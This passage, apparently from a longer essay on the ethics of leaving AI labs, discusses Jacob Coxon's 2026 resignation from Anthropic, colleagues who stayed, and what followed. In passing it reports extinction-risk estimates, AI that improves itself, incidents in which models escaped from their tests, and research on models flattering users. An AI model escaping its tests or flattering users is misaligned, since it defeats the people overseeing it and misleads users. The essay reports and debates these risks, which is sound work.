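Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics, spent about three years doing pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* describes him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's most widely used models. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and continued pretraining research there. A week before he resigned, he switched to safety research, but this didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

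He announced his resignation in seven posts on X, which Mathrubhumi reprints. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence that improves itself, and of "gambling with our lives". Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. People at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that no one should launch from a private company's Slack, the staff chat program. He told The Wall Street Journal, whose report To Vima carries, that it was "kind of insane" for this to happen on engineers' laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project. A desert site might improve security, but working in one did little to make the physicists at Los Alamos reconsider their work.

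Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He still accuses the company of acting irresponsibly because he thinks no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down together. He predicted that companies under pressure to race will end up cutting corners. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes the race safer by taking part can reject both the argument and the prediction without disputing anything Coxon saw there.

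He also said there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This smaller point may matter more than his others because, if he is right, staff overestimate how badly their rivals would behave, and fear of those rivals is the main reason they give for not slowing down.

Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he gains nothing if frightening talk about AI raises the company's value. He still has equity in OpenAI and could in theory profit from a warning that hurt Anthropic more, but he accused both companies, and an industry-wide slowdown would probably hurt both. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said he was leaving the industry altogether. If so, his biggest sacrifice was probably the pay he would have earned over the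 next few years.

### Agreeing and staying

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct, and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he thought Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself.

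Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's oversight teams, gave no number but wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, put the risk at 70 per cent unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are personal guesses, and Hubinger's is not unusual in the field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of AI.

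Neither Hubinger nor Marks explained in these posts why he stayed. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which describes the companies' situation more than it defends anyone in it. Anthropic argued in a June blog post, quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The Mint columnist asks why anyone would be safer if AI began to improve itself explosively at Anthropic first. The answer depends on whether Anthropic could control such a system, and Hubinger says the company doesn't yet have a plan for that.

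Marks came closer to giving a reason for his own job when he described the industry's tentative plan. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*, he thinks current methods can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour, and he said developers hope to build an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. If a company tries this, somebody competent has to check whether the AI doing the aligning is trustworthy, and a safety researcher who thinks the plan is reckless can still want to be that person.

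In Stanciuc's account, Coxon found the reasoning too weak to keep working under, and Hubinger found the same reasoning good enough. But they were also deciding about different jobs, since Coxon had made models more capable for three years and Hubinger studies how they go wrong. If Carlsmith is right that a person can do good inside a harmful company, Coxon was right to stop doing pretraining and Hubinger is right to stay, even if they agree about everything else. But if Hubinger stays in order to help find a plan, his reason for staying gets weaker each year without one.

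Mrinank Sharma had a job like Hubinger's and left it. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from early 2025. He worked on why models flatter their users and on defences against bioterrorists who use AI. When he resigned in February 2026, he wrote that he was proud of this work but that the world was "in peril" from a series of connected crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. He planned to study poetry, and PC Gamer quotes him saying he would move back to the UK and become "invisible for a period of time". He seems mostly to have wanted a different life, whereas Coxon left to stop taking part and to raise an alarm.

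### What a resignation changes

A researcher who resigns withdraws their labour, gives up influence inside the company, lends weight to a warning, sets an example, and changes who is left. Whether these effects favour leaving on balance depends a good deal on the researcher's job.

Coxon had stopped working on pretraining when he changed roles a week before he resigned, so his resignation withdrew only safety research that he had barely begun. Judged on effects alone, resigning was better than staying only if his warning or his example did more good than the few years of safety research he might otherwise have done. A researcher who resigns directly from pretraining withdraws work that she thinks is harmful, though the lab may soon replace much of it. When a safety researcher like Sharma resigns, the lab loses work that he thinks is useful, though a good successor would reduce that loss too.

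After four months at Anthropic, Coxon probably had little influence to lose. Hubinger has much more, because executives who want to release a dangerous model may have to overrule his team. A pretraining researcher's influence may be greatest when she is deciding whether to join or leave a lab. Dario Amodei says in his second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. But if Amodei is even partly right, a researcher whom several labs want can influence all of them by saying exactly why she left.

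The equity Coxon gave up, like the shares Kokotajlo risked, is evidence that he was sincere, not that he was right. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people at the two labs believe. A safety researcher who resigns can often add direct evidence of how models misbehave, while a pretraining researcher is a better witness to how quickly models are improving.

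Neither a researcher's expertise nor what they give up by resigning explains how far their warning spreads. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million, although both men had led safety teams. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks growing public anger about data centres had made people receptive. He also notes that people find a claim more believable once enough others repeat it, whether or not it is true. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon himself said it was basically a matter of timing, after a run of incidents in which models escaped from their tests. A researcher who resigns as a warning will therefore probably reach an audience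 closer in size to Sharma's than to Coxon's.

Paddo thinks the posts spread because people still at the labs confirmed them. If so, much of the effect of Coxon's leaving depended on colleagues who had stayed. If Hubinger had resigned a year earlier, he could not have responded as the current head of alignment science. Without Coxon, he might not have had an occasion to speak so bluntly. Hubinger also showed that a researcher can sometimes give the warning and keep the job, which makes it harder to justify resigning solely to be heard.

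Coxon ended his posts by asking lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. He did not ask them to quit. If some follow his example and leave anyway, the effect depends on which researchers they are. A pretraining researcher's exit is most likely to influence other pretraining researchers, and if several of them follow her, the lab slows down. A safety researcher who inspires his own team to leave may only make the lab less careful.

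The effect on the remaining staff is easy to underestimate. Suppose 40 of a lab's 100 researchers think the danger is serious, and 20 of those 40 resign. The lab fills their posts with people of whom one in ten shares the worry. The number of worried researchers is then:

40 − 20 + 2 = 22

The lab has as many researchers as before, but little more than half as many who would object to a reckless decision. The people who leave may also be those who would have objected first. In Granovetter's example of 100 researchers waiting for one another, losing the one who would object alone keeps the other 99 quiet. But a resignation can also lead the others to object in turn, if they see it and count it as a refusal. The loss of objectors may be larger in pretraining than in safety research, because a lab will usually replace a safety researcher with someone who cares about safety, but may choose a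 pretraining researcher for skill alone.

### Refusing to take part

Coxon acknowledged that his resignation would not by itself slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He told the Journal he did not want to participate in it. Like Rotblat, he had a reason to leave that didn't depend on changing the result. If an activity wrongly puts everyone's life at risk, a person can refuse to help with it even if it will continue without her.

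A researcher can recognise clear cases of taking part in making AI more capable, even though it's hard to say where taking part ends. If she refuses to do pretraining, she may still pay for a chatbot, which helps to fund the next model, or publish safety research that makes a product easier to sell. Coxon's case was clearer. His job was to improve model capabilities, and he suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on that work, so it would have been odd for him to keep doing it. A colleague who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the benefits clearly justify it, doesn't have that reason to stop.

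### Clean hands at other people's expense

The usual complaint against people who resign on principle is that they ease their own consciences and leave others to bear the consequences. A doctor who quits a badly run hospital in disgust may have a clear conscience, but the patients have lost a doctor. Sharma worked on defences against bioterrorism. If he was very good at it and nobody equally good replaced him, his leaving to study poetry made strangers slightly less safe.

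Some may complain that a researcher who quits keeps her own hands clean and leaves others worse off, but this is true only if staying would have helped. If a pretraining researcher leaves because she thinks her work increases the danger, then on her view other people are safer without it, or no worse off if the lab replaces her. The complaint would not have applied to Coxon if he had resigned two weeks earlier. It has some force against him because he had just moved to safety research, though hardly anyone would have come to depend on him after a week in the new role.

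Another problem with the complaint is that someone who refuses to do wrong may be thinking mainly about the people she would endanger, rather than about herself. If a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd, it would be strange to accuse him of caring too much about his record. George's objection to chemical weapons was likewise about the weapons, not his own feelings.

Sharma needs a different defence, since he was proud of his work and believed it helped. He can say that he had given it years and was free to do something else. People generally accept this from nurses and firefighters, even though their work saves lives. A critic may answer that Sharma was harder to replace than a nurse, because few people could do his job. That gave him a stronger reason to stay, and perhaps a duty to hand over his work properly. It is much harder to show that he had to stay for good, because by the same argument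 anyone with a rare and useful skill would lose the right to choose how to live.

People who stay can also be too concerned with their own innocence. Someone who says publicly that her company might kill everyone, and keeps working there, may feel that her honesty absolves her. Paddo makes this complaint about Amodei, who told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Paddo thinks Amodei lost nothing by saying this and that it changed nothing. The complaint is less fair to Hubinger, who said publicly that his employer had no plan while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

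### What a person owes after leaving

The methods that Coxon worked on stayed at Anthropic when he left. Suppose the researcher in the earlier illustration, who scored 5.1 on Lepora and Goodin's measure of blame, rejects the company's purpose and resigns. Nearly all of her score came from sharing that purpose, so her score for whatever the company does next with her methods falls to 0.1, although the methods are as dangerous as before. Changing her mind as she leaves seems too easy a way to become almost innocent. She may deserve less blame for later models and still have duties because of what she built.

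The most obvious duty is to help people deal with the harm. A former pretraining researcher may know which abilities a method tends to produce, or which tests tend to give misleading results when it is used, and she can tell regulators and evaluators as much as her confidentiality agreement and the law allow. She should also not repeat the harm by, for instance, taking what she knows to another lab that will use it in the same way. Coxon said he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing agency, and either job would suit someone who wants to make up for earlier work. But if he audits AI companies, he should first sell his OpenAI equity, or he will have the same conflict of interest that readers saw in Carlsmith's shares.

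It is less clear whether he should also give the money away. He earned it for work he now considers part of a reckless gamble, so keeping it may look hypocritical. But returning it to OpenAI would protect nobody. He could give some of it to people working on the danger, or live on it while he does such work himself, which would be harder without savings.

A researcher's responsibility probably shrinks with time after she leaves. Otherwise she could never really leave, and the company still has the methods and thousands of employees who understand them, so it could fix the problem without her. Her knowledge of the lab's systems will be out of date within a year or two, and after that she can contribute little that a current employee couldn't. But none of this means her responsibility ends on her last day, when she knows more than almost any outsider and is freer to talk than she was the day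 before.

A person who makes an accusation on leaving also owes colleagues and outsiders either an example or a milder claim. Sharma wrote that he and his colleagues constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, but El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* notes that he gave no concrete examples. If he had good reasons for discretion, as he may have, he should have made a milder claim, because colleagues can't answer a charge that vague and outsiders can't act on it.

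### What happened next, and what Coxon caused

A great deal happened in the weeks after Coxon's posts, and some of it would have happened anyway.

| Event in autumn 2026 | Connection with the resignation |
|---|---|
| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for a coordinated slowdown, 6 September | None, since it came two days earlier |
| Hubinger and Marks say publicly how worried they are, 8–9 September | Direct, since they were replying to Coxon |
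| Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" | Direct, though it committed him to nothing |
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a ban on superintelligence | Weak, since they were already working on it |
| Amodei proposes slowing the pace of AI, 12 September | Uncertain, since he gave other reasons |
| Sam Altman promises to let independent evaluators into OpenAI | Indirect at most, since he was supporting Amodei |
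| Two researchers resign from Google DeepMind, October | None apparent, since they objected to military work |

The most important of these events was Amodei's proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he wrote that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly. According to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he wanted each frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so without waiting for the others. Companies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would coordinate worldwide, including with authoritarian states. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Amodei was not asking anyone to pause training. Elon Musk and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis backed him.

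Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned, but the resignation may not have prompted it. Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* notes that the reasons he gave for worrying more were the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI was starting to improve itself. The uproar may have made him publish sooner, or made rivals more willing to support him in public, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell. He also stopped well short of the temporary ban that Coxon had raised.

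Sanders and Casar also began work on their bill before anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon. According to the Journal, they introduced it the week before he resigned, although Lichtenberg wrote two days after the resignation that Sanders was still working to introduce it. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause model development until a regulator had written new rules. Noahpinion reports that the draft included prison sentences of 20 years for people who work on superintelligence, which would make some capability researchers criminally liable for their work. The bill had not become law by early December.

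Further departures would not by themselves show that Coxon influenced anyone, because researchers were leaving regularly before he did. El Observador counts his as the twelfth public exit over such concerns since the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI. Ten of the others happened between February 2024 and March 2026. This is about one every three months in the two and a half years before he resigned, so one more by December would have been normal. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind in the same month as Coxon. To credit Coxon with another researcher's exit, we would need to know that she was undecided and that his posts persuaded her to leave.

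There is no sign that the labs slowed down much. Nolan reports that OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. In November METR found that Anthropic's research was still speeding up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange that autumn between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the revision of the company's safety policy. Amodei replied with examples of sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as supporting California's SB 53, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were real, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. A company can make all of these sacrifices and still speed up. In December, a pretraining researcher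 who had stayed at Anthropic that autumn in the hope of slowing the race was still helping to accelerate it.
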